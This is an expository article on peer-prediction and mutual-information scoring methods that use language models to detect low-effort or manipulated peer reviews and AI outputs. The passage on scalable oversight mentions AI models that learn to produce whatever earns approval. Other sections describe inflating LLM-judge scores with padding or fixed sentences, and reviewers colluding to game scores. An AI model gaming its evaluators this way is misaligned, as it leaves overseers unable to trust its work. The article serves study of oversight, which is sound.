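# Detecting low-effort or manipulated human and model output with language-model-based elicitation

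## Judging work that cannot be checked directly

Information elicitation is the design of scores or payments under which people or AI models do best by reporting what they know. Economists and computer scientists developed it for cases where someone collects judgments, such as reviews of a scientific paper or ratings of a restaurant, but has no correct answers to check them against. Since 2024, researchers have used large language models to compute such scores for ordinary written text. The model takes two independent pieces of work on the same item and estimates how much information they share. Low-effort work, whose author never properly examined the item, tends to share little with other work. So does manipulated work, which its author distorted on purpose or altered to raise its score without adding information. A low score can therefore be a sign of either, even when nobody knows the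 right answer.

### A vague review and a specific one

Peer review of scientific papers is the usual test case. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with a three-sentence review that criticises a paper because its methods "do not seem very rigorous" and its conclusions lack support. The same review would fit almost any submission. The paper also quotes part of a real review from ICLR 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. That reviewer leaned towards rejection because researchers already knew how to learn symmetric functions, cited a textbook exercise that shows it, and doubted that the method would help where prior knowledge is less exact. The submission's authors could answer that objection, and a second reader could check it.

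Ten years ago an editor could often have spotted careless reviews at a glance, since they tended to be short, clumsy or off topic. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review an ICLR submission, and the review it wrote is fluent and on topic. It praises the theory, asks for broader experiments, and lists the paper's focus on a network with one hidden layer as both a strength and a weakness. Most of that advice would suit many other papers. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which LLMs summarize papers reliably but give shallow criticism.

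Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that manuscripts with more complex prose used to be more likely to be published. Among manuscripts that showed signs of model assistance, however, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published.

Length was a poor guide to quality even before language models made long text easy to produce. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, a study at the NeurIPS 2022 conference, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, using repeated summaries, the paper's own abstract and text copied from the review form. They then randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers either the original or the padded version to grade. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. Hiring people to grade reviews is therefore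 unreliable, and someone must still get the graders to work hard. An LLM judge, meaning a language model asked directly how good a piece of work is, has a similar weakness. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-4o's scores by adding the same fixed sentences to every response.

People who complain about bad reviews often fail to distinguish between who wrote the review, whether it is right, and how much information it contains about the paper.

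Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a model wrote a text, which does not establish the text's quality. Detector labels mark 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one openly labelled AI review, and Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed the people who read the reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest margin for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely than the human ones to contain technical errors.

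Judging whether a review is right requires checking it against the paper, and often nobody with the skill has the time. Elicitation instead assesses how much information the review carries about the paper, which is different from whether it is right. A precise objection based on a misread table is wrong but carries plenty of information, while "the experiments could be broader" is nearly always right but carries almost none.

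### Peer prediction

Some judgments can be checked later, such as a weather forecaster's prediction of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which is ln 0.7 (−0.36) if it rains and ln 0.3 (−1.20) if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% cannot expect a better average score by reporting any other number. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

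A review has no next day. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed to put another reviewer's report in the place of the missing outcome, and called the method peer prediction. Each rater examines the item and sends a report to a central office. The office turns the report into a forecast of what a second, randomly chosen rater will say, and pays the first rater by how well the forecast fits what the second one did say. With the logarithmic rule the payment is

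score of rater *i* = log Pr(report of rater *j* | report of rater *i*).

The second report, the peer response, need not be correct. It only has to depend on the item.

Miller and colleagues show that paying raters for agreement, though simpler, can reward false reports. In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A buyer has an 85% chance of a good experience with a good product and a 45% chance with a poor one. A rater who had a bad experience probably bought a poor product, but the chance that the next buyer had a good experience is still 54%. A rater paid for agreement therefore does better by falsely reporting a good experience.

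Under the logarithmic rule, the same rater has a higher expected score by telling the truth. If the rater honestly reports "bad", the office forecasts a 54% chance of a good report from the next buyer, which matches the rater's belief, and the expected score is −0.69. If the rater falsely reports "good", the office forecasts 71%, which is too high, and the expected score falls to about −0.75.

The same arithmetic shows how much a rater gains by doing the work. A rater who reports "good" without trying the product expects a payment of −0.656, while one who tries it and reports honestly expects −0.632. The difference of 0.024 is the only financial reason to do the work, so if a rater needs one unit of payment to make up for the effort, the office must multiply all payments by more than 41. Honest reporting remains the best strategy when every payment is multiplied by the same positive number,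 and Miller and colleagues proved that a large enough multiplier always exists, provided that the other raters also work and report honestly.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each rater does best to report honestly if the others do too. Raters can upset this by colluding, so Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after all the reports are in, which makes collusion harder.

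In practice, the forecast has been the bigger obstacle. To predict one report from another, the office must know how reports are jointly distributed, which in the example means the figures 50%, 85% and 45%. For star ratings, it can estimate them from past data. Later researchers found ways to do without knowing the figures in advance, either by giving raters many similar tasks and learning the pattern from their answers, or by asking each rater to predict what the others will say. Both methods work best when a report is a number or a choice from a short list. They fail with free text, because hardly any two reviews are the same and no rater can write out a probability for every possible paragraph.

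A language model can provide an approximation of the missing knowledge. It is trained to predict text from the text before it, so it can assign a probability to any passage given another. With one review in the prompt, the model's probability for a second review of the same paper estimates the quantity that Miller and colleagues needed. Lu and colleagues remark that, surprisingly, this makes text easier to handle than simple ratings. But their guarantees rest on the assumption, which they call strong, that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones.

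### Measuring what two reports share

The logarithmic score leads directly to mutual information, which is how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another. For two reports *X* and *Y* it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of possible reports, p(x,y) is the chance of seeing the pair together, and p(x) · p(y) is what that chance would be if the reports had nothing to do with each other. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, proved that it equals the average gain in logarithmic score from seeing *X* before predicting *Y*.

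Suppose two honest reviewers judge many papers "good" or "bad". Both say "good" on 40% of papers, both say "bad" on 40%, and they disagree on the remaining 20%, split evenly between the two possible ways. Each reviewer says "good" half the time, so someone who has not seen the first verdict can only give each possible second verdict a probability of 50%. Someone who has seen it can give 80% to a match. Measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, seeing the first verdict gains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits when the verdicts match and loses log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32 bits when they do not. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits.

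TVD-MI is a bounded relative of the same idea. It takes the true pairs of reports and compares them with pairs matched at random, in which the two reports concern different papers, and it measures the gap by total variation distance. As Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, define it,

TVD-MI(X;Y) = ½ · Σ | p(x,y) − p(x) · p(y) |.

Random matching would put 25% of pairs in each of the four cells. The true figures are 40, 40, 10 and 10%, each 15 points away, and half the sum of the four gaps is 0.30. (Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the ½, so their values are twice as large.) This number also measures how well a guesser can tell true pairs from random ones. A guesser who calls a pair true whenever the verdicts match will do so for 80% of true pairs and 50% of random ones, a difference of 0.30, and no other rule gives a larger difference.

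The next table keeps the first reviewer honest in every row except the last and changes how the second one behaves.

| Second reviewer | Verdicts match | TVD-MI | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every paper | 80% | 0.30 | 0.28 bits |
| Flips a coin on half the papers | 65% | 0.15 | 0.07 bits |
| Always says "good" | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reads every paper, always reports the opposite | 20% | 0.30 | 0.28 bits |
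| Always says "good", and so does the first reviewer | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Skipping half the papers halves TVD-MI and cuts mutual information by about three quarters. Two reviewers who approve everything score zero, as they should, whereas a scheme that rewarded agreement would give them the top score. The fourth row shows a weakness. A reviewer who consistently swaps "good" and "bad" still gets the full score, because anyone who knows of the swap can undo it. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no truthful scheme can score honesty strictly higher than such relabelling without prior knowledge of how reports are distributed. The danger is smaller for written reviews, since a language model reads the words with their ordinary meanings, but mutual information still measures how informative a report is, not whether it is true.

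Behind the falling numbers is a theorem, the data processing inequality. If a reviewer forms an impression *X* of a paper and then does anything to it before reporting, such as blurring it, inverting it or adding noise, the result θ(X) satisfies

I(θ(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

for any independent report *Y*. Altering a report without consulting the paper again, or the other reviewer, cannot create information about what the other reviewer saw. TVD-MI obeys the same inequality. A scheme that pays each person the true mutual information is therefore incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is everyone's best strategy. Kong and Schoenebeck's version is also sturdier than the equilibrium of 2005, since honesty is best whatever the other participants do. In exchange, their central result for unknown distributions assumes an unlimited supply of similar questions from which to work out the true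 figures.

The inequality covers only what people do to the information they already have. It does not rule out their using an easier source that others also use. Two reviewers who read only the abstract will write reports that have much in common. The abstract is then a cheap signal, meaning information that takes little effort to get and on which several reports may agree. Robertson and Koyejo note a related gap, in which someone pads a response with details that another response is likely to contain, whether or not they are useful. One remedy for cheap signals is conditioning, which measures only what a report adds beyond the abstract or another known shortcut.

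### From rewarding effort to detecting its absence

Kong and Schoenebeck designed their scores as payments. Under their assumptions, a person who makes no effort receives zero on average, so a low score is also evidence of missing effort. Lu and colleagues propose using their scores for both payment and detection, and Robertson and Koyejo test theirs mainly as a detector. A payment scheme works if honest effort earns more on average over many tasks, but a detector has to separate individual pieces of work, and a single comparison is noisy.

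Two statistics describe how well a score separates good cases from bad ones. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average scores of two groups, measured in standard deviations; researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the bad cases higher. Goldberg and colleagues report a figure of this type for their padded reviews, a 0.64 chance that an evaluation of the long version beat an evaluation of the short one.

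A scheme that correctly rewards a year of reviewing may still fail to detect a single careless review. When the careful reviewer and the one who flips a coin on half the papers are each scored against an honest peer on one paper, the score can take only two values, one for a match and one for a mismatch. It separates the two reviewers with an AUC of 0.575, hardly better than guessing, and a *d* of 0.34. Averaging the scores over 50 papers raises *d* to 2.4 and the AUC to about 0.96. A full written review gives the scoring model far more to compare than one word does, but how much this helps has to be tested. A low score can also result from the peer's reviewing. Mutual information is symmetric, so a careful reviewer whose peer approves everything also scores zero.

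Supervisors of AI systems face a harder version of the editor's problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot judge unaided. A supervisor may receive a long technical analysis from a model without an answer key or the expertise to check the steps. The model may also have information that the supervisor lacks, and may have learned to produce whatever earns approval. Direct grades, whether from a person or an LLM judge, are again biased toward length and polish. Robertson and Koyejo therefore treat oversight as an elicitation problem, using a second system's answer to the same task as the second review. The comparison holds only to the extent that the two answers are independent. Two AI models may be less independent than two referees, who usually have different training and blind spots, because the models may have learned from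 much the same data. What their answers share may then come from that data instead of from the task.

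## Theory: scoring a text by how well it predicts another

A language model works one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score a text that the model did not write, researchers put some material in the prompt, force the model to continue with that text, and record the probability of each token in it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole text:

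log Pr(text | prompt) = Σ log Pr(token *k* | prompt, tokens 1 to *k* − 1).

A 100-token review with a total log probability of −210 nats has a typical probability of e^(−2.1), or 12%, per token. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

### One review in the prompt, another as the test

Lu and colleagues put one reviewer's report in the prompt and score it by the log-probability of a second reviewer's report on the same paper. They call this the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM):

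GPPM score of reviewer *i* = log Pr_model(x_j | x_i),

where x_i is the report under test and x_j is the peer response. This is Miller and colleagues' payment with the scoring model's probability as the forecast.

The theory allows each reviewer three levels of effort. A reviewer who makes no effort incurs no cost and learns nothing about the paper. Low effort has a cost c_l and yields an impression X_i^l, which may cover only how well the paper is written. High effort has a higher cost c_h and yields a fuller impression X_i, which also covers the novelty of the idea, the methods and the experiments. The high-effort impression always includes everything in the low-effort one.

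Suppose that the peer works hard and reports honestly, and that the model's probabilities are within an error ε of the true ones. Lu and colleagues prove that honest high effort then beats low effort, whatever the low-effort reviewer decides to write, by an average of at least

I(X_i; X_j | X_i^l) − ε.

The first term is the conditional mutual information, which measures what two careful reviews have in common beyond anything a skimmer could have written. The margin over a reviewer who makes no effort is at least I(X_i; X_j) − ε. A careful reviewer who misreports can gain at most ε.

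The proof compares the average scores of a careful, honest reviewer and a skimmer. H(X_j | X_i) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about the peer's report once a careful report is known. The careful reviewer would average −H(X_j | X_i) if the model's probabilities were perfect, and the model's error can lower that average by at most ε. The skimmer can average at most −H(X_j | X_i^l), because the logarithmic rule is proper, so no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities given what the skimmer knows. The difference between the two entropies is the conditional mutual information. The error enters only once because the skimmer's upper bound holds for any scoring model.

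The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how much careful reviews overlap. If one reviewer checks the proofs and the other checks the experiments, their reports may have little in common beyond what a skimmer would have noticed, and the margin then shrinks towards zero even though both worked hard. A reviewer who is the only one to find a fatal error may get little credit for it.

To turn scores into payments, Lu and colleagues multiply them by

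α = max[ (c_h − c_l) / I(X_i; X_j | X_i^l), c_h / I(X_i; X_j) ].

With this multiplier, a reviewer can gain no more than αε by departing from honest, high-effort reviewing if the peer doesn't. Suppose a careful review takes three hours and a quick one takes one, and the two mutual informations are 8 and 15 nats. Then α is 0.25, so each nat must be worth a quarter of an hour's work. With a model error of 2 nats, a reviewer could gain up to half an hour by cheating. With an error of 8 nats, the possible gain is two hours, which is all the time saved by skimming, so the guarantee is useless.

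### Subtracting a baseline

A GPPM score depends heavily on the peer's review. If that review is long or unusual, its log-probability will be low whatever the first reviewer wrote. This does not distort the first reviewer's incentives, because they cannot change what the peer writes, but it makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

In an invented example, a scoring model that has seen no other review gives the peer's review a log-probability of −210. The figure rises to −195 with a specific, careful review in the prompt, and to −207 with a generic one. These last two figures are the GPPM scores, and they are hard to interpret without the −210 baseline.

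Xu and colleagues subtract it. Their Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM) is

GEM(x, y) = log Pr_model(y | x) − log Pr_model(y),

where x is the response under test and y is the peer response. Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. The specific review scores 15 and the generic one 3, which means that the specific review makes the peer's text about 3.3 million times more probable and the generic one makes it 20 times more probable. A review that made the peer's text less probable would have a negative score. If the probabilities are the true ones, the average over many papers approaches the mutual information.

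The guarantee for GEM applies to whole sources of reviews, such as two language models that each review a large set of papers. If one source's reviews are equivalent to the other's with noise added, the noisier source cannot score more than ε higher in the long run. The theorem does not rank two sources when each one's reviews contain information that the other's lack.

The same subtraction appeared earlier in machine learning. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

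I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proposed the Difference of Entropies estimator, which estimates each entropy by a cross-entropy (the average of −log Pr_model over the observed texts) and takes the difference. Robertson, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Implementability of Information Elicitation Mechanisms with Pre-Trained Language Models*, applied it to translations and peer reviews and proved incentive-compatibility properties for it. GEM rewrites the texts first but otherwise does the same arithmetic, and Robertson and Koyejo give both methods the same label in a comparison.

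A cross-entropy is never lower than the true entropy, but the difference between two cross-entropies can be too high or too low. The estimator is such a difference, so it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. McAllester and Stratos accepted this because guaranteed lower bounds are very weak. They proved that a method that uses only N samples, assumes nothing about the distribution, and gives a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence will almost always give a bound of 2 ln N + 5 nats or less. For 300 pairs of reviews, that limit is 16.4 nats. Guaranteeing at least 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ pairs.

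### When everyone uses the same shortcut

Lu and colleagues' theorem covers a reviewer who considers slacking while the peer works, but not two reviewers who slack together. According to Lu and colleagues, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2016 paper, subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", found that when students grade one another's work, there is an equilibrium where every grader relies on the same low-effort shortcut. No grader can do better than in that equilibrium unless another does worse.

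Reviewers can raise their scores by coordinating. Suppose the two reviewers from the earlier table, whose honest verdicts match on 80% of papers, agree to call every paper good. If the scoring model's probabilities fit honest reviewers, it will still give a "good" verdict a probability of 80% after another "good" and 50% without one. Each of the two then scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, on every paper, while honest reviewers average 0.28. The mutual information between their reports is zero, as in the table's last row, but that calculation uses probabilities estimated from the colluders' own reports, which the scoring model does not.

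Kong and Schoenebeck replied to the coordination problem in a 2018 paper, *Eliciting Expertise Without Verification*. They ask each participant for the shortcut as well as for the considered answer, and then reward only what the considered answers share beyond the shortcut. In the notation used above, they replace I(X;Y) by I(X;Y|Z), where Z is the cheap signal. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) restates an identity that explains why a scoring model can measure this:

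I(X;Y|Z) = average of [ log Pr(Y | X, Z) − log Pr(Y | Z) ].

The right-hand side is how much seeing X improves the logarithmic score of someone who has already seen Z. With written reviews, researchers can give the scoring model the paper's abstract instead of having someone report the shortcut.

Lu and colleagues' version is the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM), which scores a review by log Pr_model(x_j | x_i, θ), where θ is the abstract or another synopsis of the item. Xu and colleagues' version, GEM-S, also subtracts the baseline:

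GEM-S(x, y) = log Pr_model(y | x, θ) − log Pr_model(y | θ).

In the invented example, the abstract alone raises the log-probability of the peer's review from −210 to −205.

| | Without the abstract | With the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Peer's review, no other review in the prompt | −210 | −205 |
| Peer's review, given the specific review | −195 | −194 |
| Peer's review, given the generic review | −207 | −204.5 |
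| Credit for the specific review | 15 (GEM) | 11 (GEM-S) |
| Credit for the generic review | 3 (GEM) | 0.5 (GEM-S) |

The generic review loses five sixths of its credit because most of what it shared with the peer's review was already in the abstract. The specific review loses about a quarter, so the ratio of its credit to the generic review's rises from 5 to 22.

However, the gap between careful and careless work falls from 12 nats to 10.5, so conditioning is not guaranteed to widen it. Lu and colleagues show that the guaranteed margin of high over low effort is the same in GPPM and GSPPM, I(X_i; X_j | Θ) − ε, under three conditions: the model's error is equal in both, the skimmer's impression comes entirely from the synopsis, and the synopsis reveals nothing about a careful report beyond that impression. Conditioning does shrink the margin of high effort over no effort, so skimming scores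 about as low as doing nothing.

Conditioning on the abstract would help detection by reducing noise. Reviews differ in how much of the abstract they repeat, and without conditioning this variation affects the score. If conditioning lowered the standard deviation of scores from 20 nats to 14, the gap would shrink from 12 nats to 10.5 but grow from 0.6 standard deviations (12/20) to 0.75 (10.5/14).

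Both conditions can fail. A reviewer who reads the abstract and glances at the results table knows more than the synopsis contains and keeps some unearned credit. A synopsis can also be too generous, in which case careful reviewers lose credit for points they worked out themselves. Xu and colleagues add a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors state themselves. A reviewer who repeats the authors' list of limitations then gains little, and the score depends more on original criticism.

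Conditioning removes only the shortcuts supplied to the scoring model. The two reviewers who call every paper good are not copying the abstract, so conditioning on it leaves their score at 0.68 bits if the abstract does not reveal whether a paper is good.

Another weakness of GSPPM as a payment is that it leaves out the baseline. Suppose a lazy peer writes two bland sentences, which have a log-probability of −40 given the abstract and −39 given the abstract and another bland review. GSPPM gives that other review a score of −39, far above the −194 that the specific review earned against a full-length peer review. GEM-S, which subtracts the baseline, would give the bland review 1 and the specific one 11. The baseline doesn't affect incentives when one reviewer changes behaviour and the peer does not, but it can determine whether they gain by coordinating a change.

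### From a pair of reviews to a number

Real reviews contain much besides judgments. Most reviewers begin by summarizing the paper, and each has a recognisable style. Two summaries of the same paper predict each other well, so a model that scores a review's original text can give a high score to a review that only summarizes the paper. Lu and colleagues call this version Token-Raw. Without the abstract, it failed to distinguish GPT-4's reviews from human ones.

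Their preferred version, Token-Preprocess, first has a language model rewrite both reviews in a standard form. Each judgment goes on its own line and opens with a phrase such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes". The prompt requires the model to split sentences that contain two judgments, be concise, and leave out the paper's topics, methods, findings and mathematical symbols. GEM uses the same prompt.

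The rewriting removes style and summary, but also some substance. Lu and colleagues print the rewritten version of one review of the paper on symmetric functions. It keeps the reviewer's view that the learning problem is already well understood but doesn't name the problem. Despite the instructions, it also keeps other details, including doubts about one step in the proof of a particular lemma. How much higher a careful review can score than a vague one therefore depends partly on how strictly the rewriting model follows its prompt.

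Xu and colleagues then tell the scoring model that it is the second reviewer of a paper and show it the first reviewer's rewritten judgments. For GSPPM and GEM-S, the prompt also includes the abstract, and for the other two methods it marks the abstract as missing. They add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the second reviewer's rewritten review. The baseline uses the same prompt with "Not Available" in place of the first review.

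Different models can do the rewriting and the scoring. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite conference reviews and Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download, to score them. Scoring requires the model's probabilities for a text the user supplies, and many commercial models return only the text they generate. Robertson and Koyejo note that providers are inconsistent in offering these probabilities.

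For models that give no probabilities, Lu and colleagues offer a variant called Judgment. It splits both reviews into separate judgments and asks a model how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each judgment in the peer's review, on a scale from −3 to 3. A score of 1 means that the first review makes the peer's judgment about twice as likely, 2 means about four times as likely, and −1 means about half as likely. The sum of the scores estimates pointwise mutual information in bits. If the peer made four judgments and the model scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1, the total is 4, so the first review makes the peer's review about 16 times as likely.

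The sum treats the judgments as independent, so if a peer makes one complaint in three different ways, a reviewer who anticipated it gets triple the credit. The sum includes only judgments the peer made, because nobody can list all the judgments that a reviewer might have made. A reviewer who raises 30 possible objections therefore loses nothing for the 25 that the peer does not mention, as long as they do not contradict the peer's review. Lu and colleagues present the method as a heuristic and say that it is generally not an accurate estimate of the probability.

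Another version, based on counting, sorts judgments from past reviews into 30 clusters and estimates how often two reviews of the same paper contain judgments from the same clusters. It might suit subjects that the language model knows little about, but it needs historical data, keeps only the cluster of each judgment, and did worse than the other versions.

*ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) also uses a model's answers to questions instead of its probabilities. The method scores a text against a ground-truth text, such as an instructor's review, and Wu and Hartline prove that the scores are proper. Judgment has no ground-truth text, so it uses another reviewer's opinion.

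### Where the assumptions strain

**An accurate scoring model.** Lu and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(true probability / model's probability) over the reports that peers actually write. The bound ε applies to a whole review, so small errors on individual tokens add up. If the divergence averages 0.15 nats per token, a 100-token review has an error of 15 nats, as large as the entire credit for the specific review in the example. The assumption also requires reviewers to know that the model is accurate. A reviewer who believes that the model scores long words higher has a reason to use them, even if the belief is false.

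The theorem describes a worst case, and errors that affect every review equally cancel when reviews are compared with each other. But nobody can compute ε for real reviews, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Xu and colleagues also mistakenly state the theorem with the two distributions in the divergence in the opposite order from the one the proof needs. If 1% of peers raise some objection to which the model gives zero probability, the divergence as they state it can be as small as 0.01 nats, while the one the proof needs is infinite.

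Xu and colleagues ran a consistency test. True probabilities satisfy Pr(x) · Pr(y | x) = Pr(y) · Pr(x | y), since both sides equal the probability of seeing the two reviews together. Over 5,328 pairs of reviews, the model's estimates of the two sides had a rank correlation of 0.943. This is weaker support than it looks, because both sides fall steeply as the reviews get longer. They would correlate strongly even if the model were off by more than the 10 or 15 nats that separate good reviews from poor ones.

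The size of the scores is a clearer sign of error. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o review 300 papers, and its average GEM score was 20 with a 70-billion-parameter scoring model and 48 with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Mutual information has one true value, so at least one of these figures is badly wrong. Both exceed 16.4 nats, the most that can be established from 300 pairs without assumptions, so any confidence in them depends on trust in the scoring model. One of Google's Gemini models had a slightly negative average under the strictest form of GEM-S. True conditional mutual information is never negative, but with only 300 papers, chance could explain the result.

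The two scoring models agreed much more closely on how the 20 reviewing models ranked, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A detector that looks for the lowest scores in a batch needs only the ranking, but a fixed threshold, or a payment rate such as α, has to be reset for every scoring model.

More data would not remove the problem entirely. Xu and colleagues call pointwise mutual information an unbiased estimator of mutual information, which is correct if it is computed from the true probabilities. But when the probabilities must be estimated from samples, no unbiased estimator of entropy exists, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes before considering other scoring rules.

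The theory assumes an honest and diligent peer, because a careful review scores no higher than a careless one if the peer did no work. In their test on student reviews, Xu and colleagues reduce the dependence on any one peer by averaging each review's score over all the other reviews of the same proposal.

Dishonest or habitually positive peers do more damage. Kong and Schoenebeck's earlier result, that honesty is best whatever the others do, applies to payments equal to the true mutual information, not to GPPM. In the example of the two verdicts, a reviewer who thinks a paper is bad but expects the peer to praise it anyway scores log 0.2 for honesty and log 0.8 for praise. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under GPPM, as it was in Miller and colleagues' scheme, and a community of mostly honest reviewers can sustain it. But if reviewers already praise papers routinely, the scores reward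 them for continuing to do so.

Both groups of researchers assume that **reports are independent given the item**, meaning that two reviewers' reports are related only through the paper. Reviewers break this assumption if they talk to each other or ask the same language model for help. Reports written with the same model share the objections it tends to produce and the order it tends to put them in, and the scoring method cannot distinguish that overlap from a shared reading of the paper. Xu and colleagues warn that if every peer review came from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o as the best reviewer. The data processing inequality does not prevent this problem, because a shared model gives the two reviewers a common source of text outside their own impressions. Conditioning on the abstract helps only as far as the abstract predicts what the shared model would write.

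## Theory: asking whether two responses describe the same source

The log-probability methods depend on how accurately a language model can estimate the probability of a long text. Robertson and Koyejo replace that estimate with a simpler task. Their scoring model classifies whether two responses concern the same source, such as the same paper or news story, without judging which response is better.

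### The score and its lower bound

Whoever runs the test builds two sets of pairs. In a true pair, two authors respond to the same source. In a mismatched pair, their responses concern different sources. The organiser knows which pairs are which, and so can grade the scoring model's answers without knowing whether any response is correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true pairs that the model calls "same", and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of mismatched pairs that it calls "different". The score is

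TPR + TNR − 1.

If the model answers "same" for 80% of true pairs and 10% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A model that always answers "same", or answers at random, scores 0. The score also equals the true positive rate minus the false alarm rate, 0.8 − 0.1, which discounts stock phrases. If every reviewer thanks the authors for an interesting paper, the model may answer "same" more often, but it will do so for both true and mismatched pairs.

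The score can never exceed TVD-MI. As defined earlier, TVD-MI adds up the gaps |p(x,y) − p(x) · p(y)| and halves the sum. True pairs and mismatched pairs each have probabilities that add up to 1, so the gaps where true pairs are more common have the same total as the gaps where they are less common. Each total equals TVD-MI. The score adds up p(x,y) − p(x) · p(y), with its sign, over all the pairs that the model calls "same". This sum is largest when the model answers "same" exactly where true pairs are more common, because any other rule leaves out a positive gap or lets in a negative one. Therefore

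TPR + TNR − 1 ≤ TVD-MI(X;Y)

for every scoring model, however poor. Robertson and Koyejo describe the bound as tight when the model separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it can be tight without that. In the earlier example of the two reviewers, the rule "same if the verdicts match" makes mistakes and still reaches the full 0.30.

The inequality applies to the model's long-run rates, which the organiser has to estimate. With 100 true pairs and 100 mismatched ones, a measured score of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.05, so the organiser can be 95% confident that TVD-MI is above about 0.62.

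For peer reviews, the prompt instructs the model to look for specific details in common, similar topics, and overlapping information that would be unlikely if the sources differed. The model chooses one of three answers, ranging from clear evidence of a shared source to no evidence. It may reason first, but only its final answer counts. The method therefore works with any model that returns text, even if the provider does not reveal token probabilities. Each comparison takes one call, as with an LLM judge.

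*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the question is easier. A log-probability method has to estimate how many times more common a pair of texts is among true pairs than among mismatched ones, and that factor may be in the millions. For TVD-MI, the model only has to judge whether the factor is above or below 1. *PromptNCE* (2026) also avoids token probabilities. It prompts a model to state probabilities in its answer and computes pointwise mutual information from them, so the stated probabilities have to be accurate.

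An easier question also yields less information. Two reviews that name the same unusual method are almost certainly about the same paper, so further detail can barely raise the score. A careful review and a paraphrase of the abstract might both score close to 1. An organiser could make the test harder by building the mismatched pairs from papers on nearly the same topic, which would be a rough form of conditioning.

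### What Theorem 3.3 proves

Robertson and Koyejo prefer TVD-MI to Shannon's mutual information partly because of a theorem that extends McAllester and Stratos's limit to other measures. Like that limit, it concerns distribution-free estimators, which assume nothing about the distribution of responses and use N pairs to give a lower bound on the true information with confidence 1 − δ. Theorem 3.3 limits how high that bound can be. For any whole number k, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, it is no more than

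I_max(M) = f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) · f(0), where M = 2kN².

The function f defines the measure of information, and its argument t is the ratio of a pair's frequency among true pairs to its frequency among mismatched pairs. For Shannon information, f(t) = t ln t and the ceiling is ln M. For TVD-MI, f(t) = ½|t − 1| and the ceiling is 1 − 1/M.

With N = 100 and k = 10, M is 200,000, so the ceiling is about 12.2 nats for Shannon information and 1 − 1/200,000, or 0.999995, for TVD-MI. An estimator with 95% confidence will stay within these limits at least 85% of the time. Ten times as many pairs would raise the Shannon ceiling by only 4.6 nats.

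In the proof, an adversary replaces the true distribution with a less varied one that looks the same in a small sample. In the example, the adversary keeps the 100,000 most common pairs of responses and replaces all the rarer ones with 100,000 equally likely pairs. Robertson and Koyejo call this mode collapse. No rare pair has a probability above 1 in 100,000 in either distribution, so a sample of 100 is unlikely to contain the same rare pair twice. There are 4,950 ways to pick two of the 100 draws, so the chance of a repeat is below 5% for each distribution, or below 10% (1/k) for both together. Without a repeat, the estimator cannot distinguish the two distributions and must give the same figure for both. But the collapsed distribution has only 200,000 possible pairs and so at most ln 200,000 nats of information, which means a higher figure would break the guarantee.

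The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on what anyone can certify from a finite sample without assumptions, but an estimator may not get near that limit. With k = 10, for example, the TVD-MI ceiling for two pairs is 0.9875, though nobody could certify a value close to that from so little data. The 0.62 calculated above is a better guide to what the test can establish.

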